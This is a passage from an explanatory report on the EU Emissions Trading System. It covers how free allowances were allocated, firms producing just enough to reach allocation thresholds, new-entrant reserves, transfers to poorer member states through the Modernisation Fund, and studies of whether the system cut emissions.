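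The evidence that firms aimed for the thresholds is much stronger than the estimate of how much extra clinker they produced. The clustering was absent in 2011 and appeared mainly where demand had collapsed, and cement executives had confirmed the practice in interviews. The estimate of extra clinker has a 95% range of 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes. It depends on how well the model predicts what plants would have done in a deep slump, and it assumes that the allocation rule did not affect cement prices or consumption. The allowance price was about €8 at the time. At €80, each plant's gain from reaching a threshold would have been roughly ten times as large.

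### The 15% rule since 2021

Phase IV replaced the steps with a rule that follows production more closely. Each year the authorities compare a plant's average output over the previous two years with its historical activity level. If the difference is more than 15%, they raise or lower the allocation by that exact percentage. A plant that stops operating receives no free allowances from the following year.

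Suppose the cement works, which is due 640,000 allowances a year, makes 900,000 tonnes of clinker one year and 780,000 the next. Its average of 840,000 is 16% below the historical level of one million, so it loses 16% of its allowances and gets about 537,000. If the average had been 860,000, or 14% below, it would have kept them all. After a first adjustment, the authorities change the allocation again only when the difference moves into another five-point band. A fall in the average to 18% below the historical level would therefore change nothing, but a fall to 22% below would increase the cut to 22%.

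*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1842* (2019) justifies the threshold as a way to prevent manipulation and spare plants and officials unnecessary work. Averaging two years also reduces the effect of a single bad year. A plant running at 40% of its historical level now gets 40% of its normal allocation. In Phase III it would have received half, and a small increase in output would have entitled it to the full amount.

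The 15% threshold can still make it worthwhile to overproduce. If the works made 860,000 tonnes last year and expects to make 830,000 this year, its average will be 15.5% below the historical level, and it will lose 99,000 allowances, worth €7.9 million at €80 each. Making another 10,000 tonnes of clinker would bring the difference to exactly 15% and save all of them, while the extra emissions would cost €640,000. The jump is smaller than the Phase III jump at 50%, where a plant stood to lose half its allocation. But only a plant in serious trouble came near the 50% threshold, whereas an ordinary downturn can bring a plant close to 15%.

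### Fixed or updated allocation

A fixed allocation distorts production least. If the works keeps its 640,000 allowances whatever it does, each extra tonne of clinker uses 0.8 allowances, worth €64 at a price of €80 each. The owner therefore has a reason to cut output that isn't worth that cost. The owner can also pass the cost on to customers, which gives them a reason to use less cement.

But a fixed allocation also pays plants to produce less. If the works ran at 40% of its historical level, it would emit 320,000 tonnes and could sell another 320,000 allowances for €25.6 million. Its owner could then replace the lost output with imported clinker, which would defeat the purpose of protecting domestic production.

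If allocation follows output exactly, the idle plant has no spare allowances to sell. The owner receives about 0.64 free allowances, worth €51, for each tonne of clinker produced, so the carbon cost of an extra tonne falls from €64 to €13. The owner still gains €80 for every tonne of carbon dioxide cut by making the same clinker more cleanly, but the price customers pay for clinker includes little of the carbon price.

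Sandbag's *Why Free Allocation in the EU ETS must stop urgently* argues that, among other faults, free allocation in proportion to output subsidises production and puts recycling, reuse and more economical use of materials at a disadvantage. A builder who uses less concrete cuts emissions, as does a cement maker who runs a cleaner kiln, but the builder earns no allowances.

Sandbag also objects that giving each process its own benchmark favours dirtier processes. At the 2026 values, before the border-charge factor is applied, a blast furnace receives 1.248 allowances per tonne of hot metal, while an electric arc furnace, which mostly melts scrap, receives 0.142 per tonne of ordinary steel. The EU has since dealt with part of this problem by letting plants that make iron with gas or hydrogen instead of coal use the hot metal benchmark, and makers of alternative binders use the clinker one.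 Electric arc furnaces still have their own, much lower benchmark.

Whether free allowances should follow production depends largely on what they are for. If they compensate owners for a change in the law, there is no reason to take them away when output falls, but if they are meant to keep production in Europe, they have to depend on production. Branger and colleagues preferred auctions combined with a border charge, which expose both producers and customers to the full carbon price. Until that was possible, they recommended output-based allocation for industries like cement, and warned that adding more steps would only give firms more thresholds to aim for.

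Updating also makes the total harder to control. If every plant's allocation grows with its output, a boom raises the claims on a limited number of free allowances. The EU then has to scale all claims down, draw on a reserve or auction fewer allowances. Harrison and colleagues add that updating on output or capacity distorts decisions less than updating on emissions.

### Tying free allowances to investment

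The 2023 reform attached the first conditions to free allocation. A plant can lose 20% of its free allowances if it ignores the recommendations of an energy audit. The most polluting fifth of plants under each product benchmark face the same cut unless they have an approved plan for reaching climate neutrality.

The July 2026 proposal would go much further. From 2031, most operators would have to invest the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU, according to A&O Shearman's *The revision of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2026). An operator would receive 80% of its allowances in yearly instalments once the authorities had approved its investment plan. The authorities would hold back the other 20% until they confirmed that the operator had carried out the investments, spent enough and significantly reduced the plant's emissions. They would have up to two years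 after each five-year period to confirm this.

For example, the owner of a glassworks due 100,000 allowances a year for 2031–2035 would have to invest their full value, which is €40 million at €80 each. The works would receive 80,000 allowances a year, and the authorities would hold back the remaining 100,000 over the five years, worth €8 million, possibly until the end of 2037. Several firms could pool their obligations and spend the money at one site. The most efficient 10% of plants would be exempt, as would low-carbon plants and those already carrying out projects with certain EU funding.

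Supporters argue that industry has had free allowances for two decades without changing enough in return. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, said, "Free allocation does not mean free cash" (S&P Global, 2026). From 2021 to 2025, the steelmakers ArcelorMittal, Thyssenkrupp and Voestalpine received free allowances worth €25.7 billion and committed €3.2 billion of their own capital to cutting emissions, according to figures cited in *Conditionalities, Earmarking, Frontloading* (Nguyen and Moscovici, 2026).

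The companies needed allowances to cover their own emissions, so the gap between those figures does not mean they had €22 billion to spare. The proposed condition has the same problem. A plant that uses all its free allowances has none to sell, so its owner would have to find the €40 million elsewhere and also buy allowances to replace the ones held back.

The penalty may also be too weak. If losing the withheld 20% were the only consequence, the owner of the glassworks could abandon the plan, saving €40 million and losing €8 million. The condition would then mainly influence firms that were already close to investing, and some firms would meet it with projects they had already decided on. Its effect depends heavily on which spending qualifies and what counts as a significant cut in emissions, and the Commission would settle many of these details later. A&O Shearman expects resistance over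 paperwork, timing and this uncertainty.

Nguyen and Moscovici support conditions but expect them to help only a little. A chemical plant can't switch to clean hydrogen if nobody supplies it, and a steelmaker needs plentiful low-carbon electricity for an arc furnace. They also want governments to spend at least a quarter of their auction revenue on cutting industrial emissions. The European Environmental Bureau objects to the wider package in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026), arguing that it rewards polluters and undermines firms that have already invested in production without fossil fuels.

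An operator that moved production out of the EU would have to return the allowances it had received for that five-year period. This would discourage firms from collecting allowances and then leaving. Like the closure rules of Phases I and II, it would also give some owners a reason to keep running plants they would otherwise shut.

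## Reserves for new entrants and the distortions they cause

A company that builds a plant under an existing cap can buy allowances like any other operator. But in every phase, governments or the EU have set some aside to give to newcomers for free.

Reserves for new entrants are usually defended as fair, because a new cement works that has to buy allowances seems to be at a disadvantage to an old one next door that gets them free. Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues (2005), in *The Ten-Year Rule*, agree that the newcomer misses out on a transfer of wealth but ask whether this changes what anyone builds or produces. Suppose the old works receives 600,000 allowances a year whatever it does. Each allowance it uses is one it can't sell, so an extra tonne of output costs both works the same. The free allowances make the old owner richer but don't let it profitably undercut the new one.

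Newcomers also have not suffered a loss that needs compensation. Grandfathering partly compensated owners who had invested before carbon had a price, whereas a company that builds later can take the price into account. Fairness does not settle the matter either. Harrison and colleagues list seven principles of fair allocation and note that many of them conflict. For example, a level playing field suggests giving newcomers the same free allowances as everyone else, while "polluter pays" suggests giving no free allowances at all.

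The economists' reply depends on an old plant keeping its allowances after it closes. Almost every government took away the allowances of plants that closed, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running, so newcomers had to compete with subsidised rivals. The reply also assumes that companies can borrow easily. An established firm with free allowances needs to borrow less, while a newcomer has to buy its allowances with money from lenders who worry about the carbon price. In 2005 the market was so new that it was also unclear whether newcomers would find enough allowances for sale. Åhman and colleagues therefore accepted reserves for newcomers, provided that all governments used the same rules.

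Governments also wanted the jobs and tax revenue that new plants bring. A government that offered newcomers nothing risked losing them to a more generous neighbour, and all 25 member states created a reserve.

### National reserves in Phases I and II

According to the first official figures, governments had set aside almost 4% of Phase I allowances, mainly for new plants and auctions. In a study for WWF, *The environmental effectiveness and economic efficiency of the European Union Emissions Trading*, Matthes, Graichen and Repenning (2005) compared the Phase I plans of six states and found that the size of the reserve varied widely. Germany and Spain had cut theirs considerably while bargaining over their caps. Reserves are easy to cut because many of the firms that would use them don't exist yet and so can't lobby for a share, as existing firms can.

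Britain, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland gave out their reserves on a first come, first served basis. If a reserve holds five million allowances and six identical plants each qualify for a million, the first five to apply get their full amount and the sixth gets nothing. Sharing the reserve pro rata, which none of the six governments chose, would give each plant about 833,000, but no investor would know the figure until the last plant had applied.

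Germany and Italy instead promised to refill their reserves if they ran out. This gave investors certainty but left the governments to find the extra allowances. According to Åhman and colleagues, Italy and Poland planned to buy them on the market, while Germany added the allowances it took back from closed plants to its reserve. Matthes and colleagues preferred the Dutch arrangement, which had one reserve for projects the government already knew about and another for unexpected ones, so a company with a late but genuine project did not have to compete for allowances with plants that had been planned for years.

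A reserve could also be too large. Allowances that governments still held in reserve made up about half of the 2005 surplus. If a government sells what is left at the end of a phase, it adds to supply as a more generous allocation would, and if it cancels the remainder, the cap is tighter than planned.

Since a new plant has no past output, most governments set its allocation by multiplying a benchmark by forecast production. Sweden and Poland used a forecast for the individual plant, which gave its owner a reason to exaggerate. EU rules barred the two governments from correcting the allocation during the phase. Denmark, Finland, Austria and Italy based the forecast on the plant's capacity and standard running hours for its technology. This was harder to manipulate, but Denmark and Finland assumed different running hours even though their electricity systems are closely connected.

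The benchmarks differed too, even for identical products. Many governments gave a new power station enough allowances for the fuel it planned to burn, so a coal plant received more than a gas plant of the same size. Sweden was stricter. Among new energy plants, it gave allowances only to those that produced both heat and electricity.

### A subsidy for owning a plant

Ellerman (2008), in *New Entrant and Closure Provisions*, analysed what happens when new plants receive free allowances and closed ones lose them. He compared market outcomes with and without these rules, assuming that firms maximise profit, and concluded that the rules mainly affect capacity, leading companies to build too many plants and close too few.

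The reason is that an owner receives the allowances only by having a plant. An investor will build one, or keep one open, if:

Yearly earnings above running costs + yearly value of free allowances ≥ yearly fixed costs

A new plant's fixed costs include construction, while an old plant's are mostly upkeep, because its owner can't recover the construction cost. Free allowances lower the amount either plant has to earn from its customers.

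The table shows the subsidy per megawatt for a new power station that receives enough allowances to cover its emissions. The running hours, the gas plant's emissions and the €18 allowance price come from Åhman and colleagues. The coal plant's emissions are an assumed figure for a modern station. The last row assumes a constant allowance price, an interest rate of 8% and a grant lasting 14 years, the period that Germany guaranteed to entirely new plants.

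| Per megawatt of capacity | New coal plant | New gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 5,694 MWh | 5,694 MWh |
| Emissions per MWh | 0.75 tonnes | 0.42 tonnes |
| Free allowances per year | 4,271 | 2,391 |
| Value per year | €77,000 | €43,000 |
| Value today of 14 years' allowances | €634,000 | €355,000 |

A 500-megawatt station would receive a 14-year grant worth about €317 million if it burns coal and €177 million if it burns gas. The coal plant's yearly grant is €34,000 per megawatt larger, which exactly covers the extra cost of its emissions. While the grant lasts, the carbon price therefore gives the investor no reason to choose gas.

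Once the plant is built, the grant does not affect how its owner runs it from hour to hour, because the grant does not depend on hourly output. An extra megawatt-hour from the gas plant still uses 0.42 allowances, worth about €7.60. The carbon price still influences which plants run, but it has much less influence on which plants companies build.

The excess capacity then lowers electricity prices. Suppose the gas plant has fixed costs of €80,000 per megawatt a year. With the grant, it needs to earn only €37,000 above its running costs, so investors keep building until competition brings earnings down to that level. If they expect the grant to last for the plant's whole life, the average electricity price ends up about €7.60 per megawatt-hour lower than without the grant. That is as much as the carbon price adds to the gas plant's running costs, so customers have less reason to save electricity.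 This matches Ellerman's conclusion that the rules lower the price of output and increase its quantity.

He found the effect on emissions ambiguous, because it depends on which plants make up the excess. New gas plants that displace old coal plants reduce the demand for allowances, while old coal plants that stay open increase it. If the cap is binding, these changes affect the allowance price but not total emissions.

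### Coal, gas and wind

Åhman and colleagues compared four power plants, using costs from a simulation of the American electricity market. The costs in the table are in euros per megawatt-hour, and those for existing plants exclude construction costs that the owner can no longer avoid.

| Plant | Cost without carbon | Carbon cost | Full cost | Cost to the owner if allowances depend on having the plant |
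|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing coal | 28 | 20 | 48 | 28 |
| Existing gas | 32 | 10 | 42 | 32 |
| New gas | 39 | 7 | 46 | 39 |
| New wind | 41 | 0 | 41 | 41 |

Wind has the lowest full cost and the old coal plant the highest. The order reverses once the government gives each new plant allowances for its expected emissions and takes allowances away from each plant that closes. The owner then keeps the old coal plant, and an investor choosing between the new plants picks gas over wind.

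If wind received the same grant as new gas, worth €7 per megawatt-hour, it would cost €34 and be the better new investment. But the old coal plant would still cost its owner only €28, because closing it would forfeit €20 of allowances per megawatt-hour. Åhman and colleagues therefore suggest using the same benchmark for every fuel, both for grants to new plants and for withdrawals from closed ones. At €7 for every plant, wind would cost €34, existing gas €35, new gas €39 and existing coal €41. This restores the order of the full costs, although it still subsidises building or keeping a plant.

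The same figures show why governments found it hard to act alone. If one country offers newcomers nothing and its neighbour offers grants based on expected emissions, a company can build wind in the first for €41 or gas in the second for €39. The company would choose gas, which gives the first country a reason to offer grants too.

Matthes and colleagues found this problem in the actual plans. In five of the six countries, the rules for new power stations largely cancelled the incentive to choose a low-carbon plant. Italy's complicated rules could even make a dirtier technology more profitable. Britain came out best, partly because it also gave existing power stations a smaller free allocation, so their owners had less to lose by closing them. That allocation covered 72% of the stations' past emissions, compared with 92.6% in Germany.

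Germany's long guarantees made its grants especially valuable to investors. An entirely new plant could receive free allowances for up to 14 years, and one that replaced an old plant could receive them for up to 18. The European Commission later rejected such guarantees when it reviewed the Phase II plans. Comparing national rules shows what they rewarded, but it can't show how many coal plants companies built because of the entry grants, since fuel prices, permits and expectations about later phases also affected what they built.

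### The ten-year rule

Åhman and colleagues proposed basing each year's free allocation on a plant's record from ten years earlier. If a government had started with average emissions in 2000–2002, it would have used that figure until 2011, then the 2001–2003 average for 2012, and so on. A plant that closed would keep receiving allowances for ten years. For its first ten years, a newcomer would receive allowances based on a benchmark, its capacity and standard running hours. After that, its allocation would be based on its own record.

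The delay makes it less worthwhile to keep a plant open, or to produce more, for the sake of future allowances:

Value today of an allowance received in ten years = price in ten years ÷ (1 + interest rate)¹⁰

At a price of €20 and an interest rate of 10%, the future allowance is worth €7.71 today, so the incentive is about 60% weaker than if the owner received it immediately. The rule would still avoid giving existing firms allowances forever, which the American sulphur dioxide programme nearly did.

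The 60% figure depends on a high interest rate and a constant allowance price. At a 5% interest rate, the future allowance is worth €12.28 today, a reduction of only 39%. If the allowance price also rises by 5% a year, as it roughly should with unlimited banking, the future allowance is worth the full €20 and the delay achieves nothing. Firms may still value it at less because they doubt that the rule will last ten years.

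The rule would also address closures better than entry, because newcomers would still receive their first ten years of allowances without delay, which would subsidise new capacity. Åhman and colleagues acknowledge that the best argument for giving allowances to new plants disappears once old plants can close without losing theirs. Political support would have been hard to win too, because a firm could close a European plant, produce abroad and still collect allowances for a decade.

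They also suggested that a second ten-year transition, from free allocation to auctions, might be even better. If everyone has to buy allowances, newcomers need no reserve and owners lose no allowances by closing a plant. The EU broadly did this for electricity in 2013. For industry, it kept free allocation but shortened the delay, so since 2021 allocations have followed average output in the previous two years.

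### The EU-wide reserve in Phase III

In 2013 a single EU reserve replaced the national ones. It was open to new industrial plants and to existing ones that significantly expanded their capacity. Power stations could not draw on it for the electricity they produced, which ended the grants that had favoured new coal plants over gas.

The reserve started as 5% of all Phase III allowances, or about 780 million. The EU took out 300 million of these to fund demonstration projects through the NER 300 programme, which left 480.2 million for newcomers and expanding plants. By June 2021, governments had assigned 178.3 million of them to 1,392 installations, of which 505 were new and 887 were expansions, according to the European Commission's *Functioning of the European Carbon Market in 2020* (2021). The yearly amount rose from 11.7 million in 2013 to about 29 million in 2019 and 2020.

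Newcomers and expanding plants used 37% of what was left for them, or 23% of the original reserve. Over the same period, existing plants lost about 585 million free allowances because they had closed, cut production or reduced capacity. That was more than three times the number issued from the reserve, so the EU could have supplied every newcomer and expansion from allowances that other plants no longer qualified for. A reserve was still useful at the start because nobody knew how many plants would close or how soon, but it could have been much smaller than 5%.

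Paying for NER 300 with allowances made its budget depend on their price. The 300 million allowances would have raised €6 billion at €20 each, close to the price when Phase II began, but €2.4 billion at €8. The campaign group Sandbag calls the programme a failure in *EU ETS Reform*, a brief written for negotiations on the 2023 reform. Sandbag regards NER 300 as a gamble on innovation and would have preferred subsidies for cleaner technologies that already worked but were too expensive.

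Selling the allowances early also increased the supply available to firms while a surplus was building up. So few newcomers and expanding plants applied that most or all of the 300 million allowances would probably have stayed unused in the reserve otherwise.

### The current reserve and the 2026 proposal

Phase III ended with 301.9 million allowances unused. Under the original rules, they would all have gone to the Market Stability Reserve, but the EU redirected 200 million to a new entrants' reserve for Phase IV. Sandbag puts the total carried over at 320 million, which implies that about 120 million came from other free allowances that no plant had received.

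Sandbag objected that such reserves let plants emit more than the yearly cap. The allowances were part of the Phase III cap, so using them does not raise the combined total for the two phases, but it can raise Phase IV emissions above that phase's cap. Sandbag wanted the EU to release them only if the previous year's emissions had stayed within the cap. It also warned that new hydrogen plants would draw on the reserve, and estimated that planned growth in renewable hydrogen could require 84 million free allowances in 2026–2030.

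So far the reserve has grown. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) uses the group's own simulator to estimate that it held 486 million allowances at the end of 2025. In Phase IV, allowances that plants lose by closing or producing less go into the reserve, and those for new and growing plants come out of it. The increase of about 166 million therefore suggests that European industry has shrunk more than it has expanded under these rules. At the average Phase III withdrawal rate of 22 million a year, the reserve would last almost 22 years.

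Graichen and colleagues report that the Commission's July 2026 proposal would keep the 200 million allowances taken from the Market Stability Reserve in the new entrants' reserve instead of returning them. This choice matters more since Parliament and governments agreed in October to keep invalidation, which the Commission had wanted to end, so allowances returned to an already full Market Stability Reserve would expire.

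The proposal would also set aside 400 million allowances for an Investment Booster, a fund for cleaner industrial production in 2028–2030. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive 2003/87/EC and Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (2026), the fund would pay energy-intensive industries a fixed premium for low-carbon investment. It would be first come, first served, like the early national reserves, and A&O Shearman expects this to reward firms whose projects are ready.

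Bloomberg's *EU Designs €30 Billion Carbon Market Tool to Avoid Permit Deluge* (2026), published before the proposal came out, cited unnamed people with knowledge of the plan who said the 400 million allowances would come from the new entrants' reserve and from the buffer that limits cuts in free allocation. If 200 million have to stay in the reserve, Sandbag's estimate leaves at most 286 million for the fund, so at least 114 million would have to come from the buffer. As with NER 300, the EU would be funding new technology by selling allowances meant for newcomers, and much of the money could go to firms already in the system.

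Spreading the sales over several years, as the Commission planned, would soften their effect on the price but not reduce the number of allowances sold. Forecasts of supply differ on what happens to the rest of the reserve. Sandbag assumes that all of it will gradually reach the market. Graichen and colleagues count the Investment Booster's 400 million as new supply but assume that newcomers use none of the reserve before 2040. If newcomers do use some before then, the oversupply will be larger than Graichen and colleagues predict. With 200 million allowances left, the reserve could still supply newcomers and growing plants for about nine years at the Phase III rate.

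## Transfers to poorer member states

Since 2013 the system has raised more than €270 billion, according to the European Commission, and about three quarters has gone to national governments. Poorer states get more of this money than they would if it were divided by emissions alone. They receive a larger share of auction revenue, as well as payments from a Modernisation Fund, and some could also give power stations free allowances in return for investment.

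None of these transfers raises the cap. Since governments lost the power to issue extra allowances to their own firms, any gain for one state has had to come from allowances that would otherwise have been auctioned for another state or for that state itself.

### Dividing the auctions

In Phase IV, governments divide 90% of the auctioned allowances in proportion to their plants' verified emissions in 2005, or the 2005–2007 average if that was higher. Because the base years are past, no state can raise its share by emitting more, and a state that has closed its coal-fired stations keeps the income. The rule also rewards past pollution, so Sweden, which already got most of its electricity from hydroelectric and nuclear power, receives little per inhabitant.

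The other 10% is the solidarity share. It goes to 16 states whose economic output per person was at most 90% of the EU average in 2013. The law gives each of them a percentage supplement on its emissions-based share:

State's allowances = total auctioned × state's share of base emissions × 0.9 × (1 + supplement)

Poland's plants produced roughly a tenth of the base emissions, and its supplement is 39%. If governments auctioned 600 million allowances in a year, Poland would get 60 million without the transfer. With it, Poland would start from 54 million, and the supplement would raise that to about 75 million. At €80 each, the extra 15 million would be worth €1.2 billion.

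The next table applies the supplements listed in the law to other states.

| State | Supplement | Change compared with a split by emissions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 56% | +40% |
| Bulgaria, Romania | 53% | +38% |
| Poland | 39% | +25% |
| Greece | 17% | +5% |
| Spain | 13% | +2% |
| Germany, France and others | None | −10% |

Every state gives up a tenth of its share and needs a supplement of about 11% to recover it. Spain's supplement is only slightly larger, so it barely gains. In Phase III, Belgium, Luxembourg and Sweden had supplements of 10% and Italy had one of 2%, but all four still received less than a plain split would have given them. Phase III also reserved a separate 2% share for nine eastern states whose emissions had fallen far below their Kyoto base-year level by 2005.

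### Free allowances for power stations

Power companies had to start buying nearly all their allowances in 2013, but ten states could apply for an exception. They qualified if they were poor and depended heavily on one fossil fuel, or if they had weak links to the main European grid. Bulgaria, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Lithuania, Poland and Romania used the exception, while Latvia and Malta did not.

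A government could give companies free allowances for up to 70% of the emissions from generating power for domestic customers in 2013, with the limit falling to zero in 2020. This left the government fewer allowances to auction, so its treasury lost revenue. In return, the companies had to invest at least the value of their free allowances in projects from a national plan.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, examined the exception in a 2020 report on free allocation. It found that the power sectors of the eight states had cut their carbon intensity much more slowly than those elsewhere in the EU. In Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania, companies had used much of the investment to improve existing lignite and hard coal power stations.

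These countries started with more coal and less money, so their slow progress is weak evidence against the transfers. The companies' investments are stronger evidence, because refurbishing a lignite station somewhat reduces the fuel it burns for the same electricity but also gives its owner a reason to run it for longer.

The EU kept the option for Phase IV and required competitive bidding for larger projects. Only Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania used it, and the 2023 reform phased it out early. By then, several governments had moved allowances into the Modernisation Fund, where outside reviewers check the projects.

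### The Modernisation Fund

The fund started with 2% of the cap for 2021–2030 and ten beneficiaries, eastern states whose output per person was below 60% of the EU average in 2013. The 2023 reform added 2.5% of the cap for 2024–2030 and opened this second part to Greece, Portugal and Slovenia as well, by raising the threshold to 75% of the average in 2016–2018.

Under the present caps, the two parts come to about 440 million allowances, worth €35 billion at €80 each. Poland gets 43% of the first part and 34% of the second, about 170 million allowances in total.

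The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, manages the money, but national governments choose the projects. Most of the money has to go to priority areas such as renewable energy, grids and energy efficiency, where the EIB only has to confirm that projects qualify. Other projects go to an investment committee made up of the Commission, the EIB, the beneficiaries and three other member states, which examines whether each project is viable and how much it would cut emissions. The fund can cover up to 70% of the cost of these non-priority projects.

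By mid-2025 the fund had paid out about €19 billion. Part of that came from allowances that member states, including the Czech Republic and Romania, had added from their other entitlements.

Gas has caused the most argument. The original rules excluded coal, apart from some district heating in Bulgaria and Romania, but allowed gas. In 2022, for example, the Commission approved a restructuring plan for Romania's main lignite company that drew on the fund to build solar parks and two gas-fired power stations.

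Environmental groups objected that a climate fund should not pay for new gas plants, which can run for decades. Governments replied that gas emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same electricity, and that cities with coal-fired district heating had few quick alternatives. The governments' case is stronger for heating than for large power stations. A gas-fired power station that opens in 2028 will need allowances well into the 2040s, when hardly any new allowances will be issued under either the present cap or the proposed one.

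Under a compromise in the 2023 reform, the new 2.5% cannot support power stations that burn fossil fuels. Money from the original 2% can still go to gas-fired generation if the allowances are auctioned before the end of 2027 and the project meets conditions on sustainability and energy security. Solidarity allowances that a government moves into the fund can also pay for gas-fired generation.

### Whether the transfers bought consent

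In January 2008, the Commission proposed the single falling cap, full auctioning for power stations and a 10% solidarity share. Poland, which got about nine tenths of its electricity from coal, threatened to veto the package. Nicolas Sarkozy, who was leading the negotiations as president of France, met eastern European leaders in Gdańsk a few days before the December summit. The final deal added the exception for power stations and the extra 2% share. All the leaders had to agree, and both concessions went mainly to states that had been holding out.

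The conclusions of the October 2014 leaders' summit set out both the faster fall in the cap after 2020 and the payments to poorer states. They renewed the solidarity share and the power station option and created the fund. Ewa Kopacz, Poland's prime minister, had also threatened a veto, and she presented the result at home as a success. The leaders again needed unanimity, so it is reasonable to think the payments helped secure agreement on the cap.

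The 2018 reform mostly wrote the 2014 terms into law. It also let Greece, whose income was slightly too high to qualify for the fund, claim up to 25 million allowances to pay for cleaner electricity on its islands. This provision appears to have been designed for one government, but that doesn't show that Greece would have voted no without it.

Legislators also went beyond what the leaders had agreed in 2014 by starting the Market Stability Reserve early and then strengthening it. Poland challenged the early start in court, arguing in part that it departed from the leaders' agreement, and lost in June 2018. Ordinary changes to the system need only a qualified majority of governments, so a state that accepts compensation at a summit can later be outvoted on tightening the market.

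The link between transfers and support is weakest for the 2023 reform. Poland was due to receive more than any other state from the enlarged fund, yet it voted against the reform, which passed anyway. The larger fund and a separate fund of up to €65 billion for households and small firms affected by ETS2 may have helped keep the support of other eastern governments. But the fact that a government gained money and voted yes is only weak evidence that the money decided its vote.

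### The fund after 2030

The July 2026 proposal would continue the fund at 2% of the cap for 2031–2040. A further 0.5% would support projects in the same states through the Industrial Decarbonisation Bank, a planned EU fund for cleaner industry. The table compares the proposal with the present rules, using Graichen and colleagues' figure of 5.1 billion allowances for the proposed cap over the decade.

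| | Present fund | Proposed fund |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cap | 2% for 2021–2030, plus 2.5% for 2024–2030 | 2%, plus 0.5% through the Bank |
| Approximate number of allowances | 440 million | 128 million |
| Output per person, compared with the EU average | Below 60% in 2013, or below 75% in 2016–2018 | Below 75% in 2022–2024 |
| Minimum share for priority areas | 80% or 90%, depending on the source | 95% |
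| Fossil fuels | Some gas projects allowed | No support for power generation or fuel transport |

The allowance price would have to more than triple for the new endowment to be worth as much as the old one. The European Commission would make up part of the shortfall by requiring the fund's beneficiaries to put their solidarity allowances into it. If governments auction 2.5 billion allowances over the decade, the solidarity share would be 250 million, about twice the fund's own endowment. But poorer states already receive those allowances and can spend the proceeds more freely than money from the fund, so the transfer would enlarge the fund without giving them any more money.

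Spain, Cyprus, Malta and Slovenia would keep their solidarity allowances outside the fund but would have to spend the revenue on priorities the EU sets. The fund would then have 12 beneficiaries, and Slovenia would no longer be one of them. The Commission could also propose suspending payments if breaches of the rule of law threatened the sound management of the money.

The Investment Booster's 400 million allowances would be available first come, first served. Firms in richer states may have projects ready sooner, so the Commission would reserve 100 million of the allowances for states that pass the Modernisation Fund's income test. After 18 months the reserved amount would drop to 60 million. Any of these left in 2031 would go to the Modernisation Fund.

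The Commission wants more control because governments have been slow to spend their revenue and have put little of it into industry. Nguyen and Moscovici calculate that governments, excluding Germany and the Netherlands, received €112 billion between 2021 and 2024 but spent only €53 billion. They could trace just 8% of that spending to cleaner industry.

The proposal differed from what poorer states had asked for. Before it came out, 12 governments, including those of Greece, Hungary, Latvia and Poland, called for a larger fund after 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Twelve EU Nations Push to Boost Carbon Fund for Poorer States*. Poland and its allies also wanted the fund to support every zero-emission technology, possibly including nuclear power, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Fundusz Modernizacyjny wesprze atom?* (2026). Interia Biznes' *Wiceminister stanowczo o reformie ETS* reported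 that Krzysztof Bolesta, Poland's deputy climate minister, rejected a related plan to send part of the revenue from allowances to the EU.

Member states' positions on the cap follow income less closely. Portugal benefits from the fund and Spain from the solidarity share, yet both joined Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden in asking to keep the cap's present rate of decline until 2036. Italy and Austria receive neither transfer, but they side with eight poorer states that want free allocation to last longer.

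That alliance matters because four or more governments representing over 35% of the EU's population can block a law. In *10 EU countries demand up to extra decade of carbon pollution permits*, Makuch (2026) took a letter from ten governments, sent just before the proposal came out, as a sign that such a minority existed. Italy, Austria and the eight poorer states have about 38% of the population. Without Poland they would have about 30%, and without Romania just under 34%, so a better offer on the fund to either country could break the minority. Losing Italy would also break it, but Italy would gain nothing from a larger fund.

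## Whether the system cut emissions while prices were low

From 2012 to 2017, an allowance mostly cost less than €10 and firms held far more allowances than they needed, yet emissions from the covered plants kept falling. They might have fallen without a carbon price, because the recession had cut factory output, subsidised wind farms were displacing coal power, and some heavy industry would have left Europe anyway. Comparing emissions with the cap doesn't show whether the system caused the fall, because plants can stay below a loose cap without cutting anything.

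*The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) reports that emissions from covered sectors halved between 2005 and 2024, while those from other sectors fell by only 17%. This comparison also doesn't settle whether the system cut emissions, because competition from China and the financial crisis hit factories harder than they hit cars and farms.

To isolate the system's effect, researchers need to estimate what the same plants would have emitted without it. Ellerman and Buchner had to build their estimate from baseline figures that firms had reason to inflate, so they could estimate the cuts only roughly. Later researchers mostly used emitters outside the system as a comparison.

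### Two ways to build a counterfactual

One method compares regulated plants with similar unregulated ones. This is possible because the system covers only combustion plants above 20 megawatts. For example, two otherwise similar firms could each have 30 megawatts of boilers. The first has a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant, so its larger plant is in the system. The second has two 15-megawatt plants, and both are exempt.

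Researchers match such firms or plants and compare how their emissions change. If regulated plants go from 100,000 tonnes to 80,000 and their matches go from 100,000 to 90,000, the estimated cut is 10,000 tonnes, or 11%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount without the system, and researchers can check whether they moved together only for the years before it began.

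The other method, called synthetic control, builds an artificial comparison for a whole sector. For example, if a mix of 70% transport emissions and 30% heating emissions closely tracked a country's industrial emissions until 2004, the same mix after 2005 gives an estimate of what industrial emissions would have been without the carbon price. This method can cover large power stations, which have no unregulated counterparts. But any later shock that hits only industry looks like an effect of the carbon price.

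### Estimates for whole sectors

In *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated that covered sectors emitted 11.5% less in 2008–2016 than they would have without the system. They used a version of synthetic control for 25 member states. Plants had not reported their emissions to the system before 2005, so Bayer and Aklin reconstructed the earlier figures from the sector totals governments send to the United Nations.

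They estimate the total saving at about 1.2 billion tonnes, which is 7.5% of covered emissions and 3.8% of all EU emissions. The 11.5% is probably higher than the 7.5% because it is an average across countries that gives a small country the same weight as Germany.

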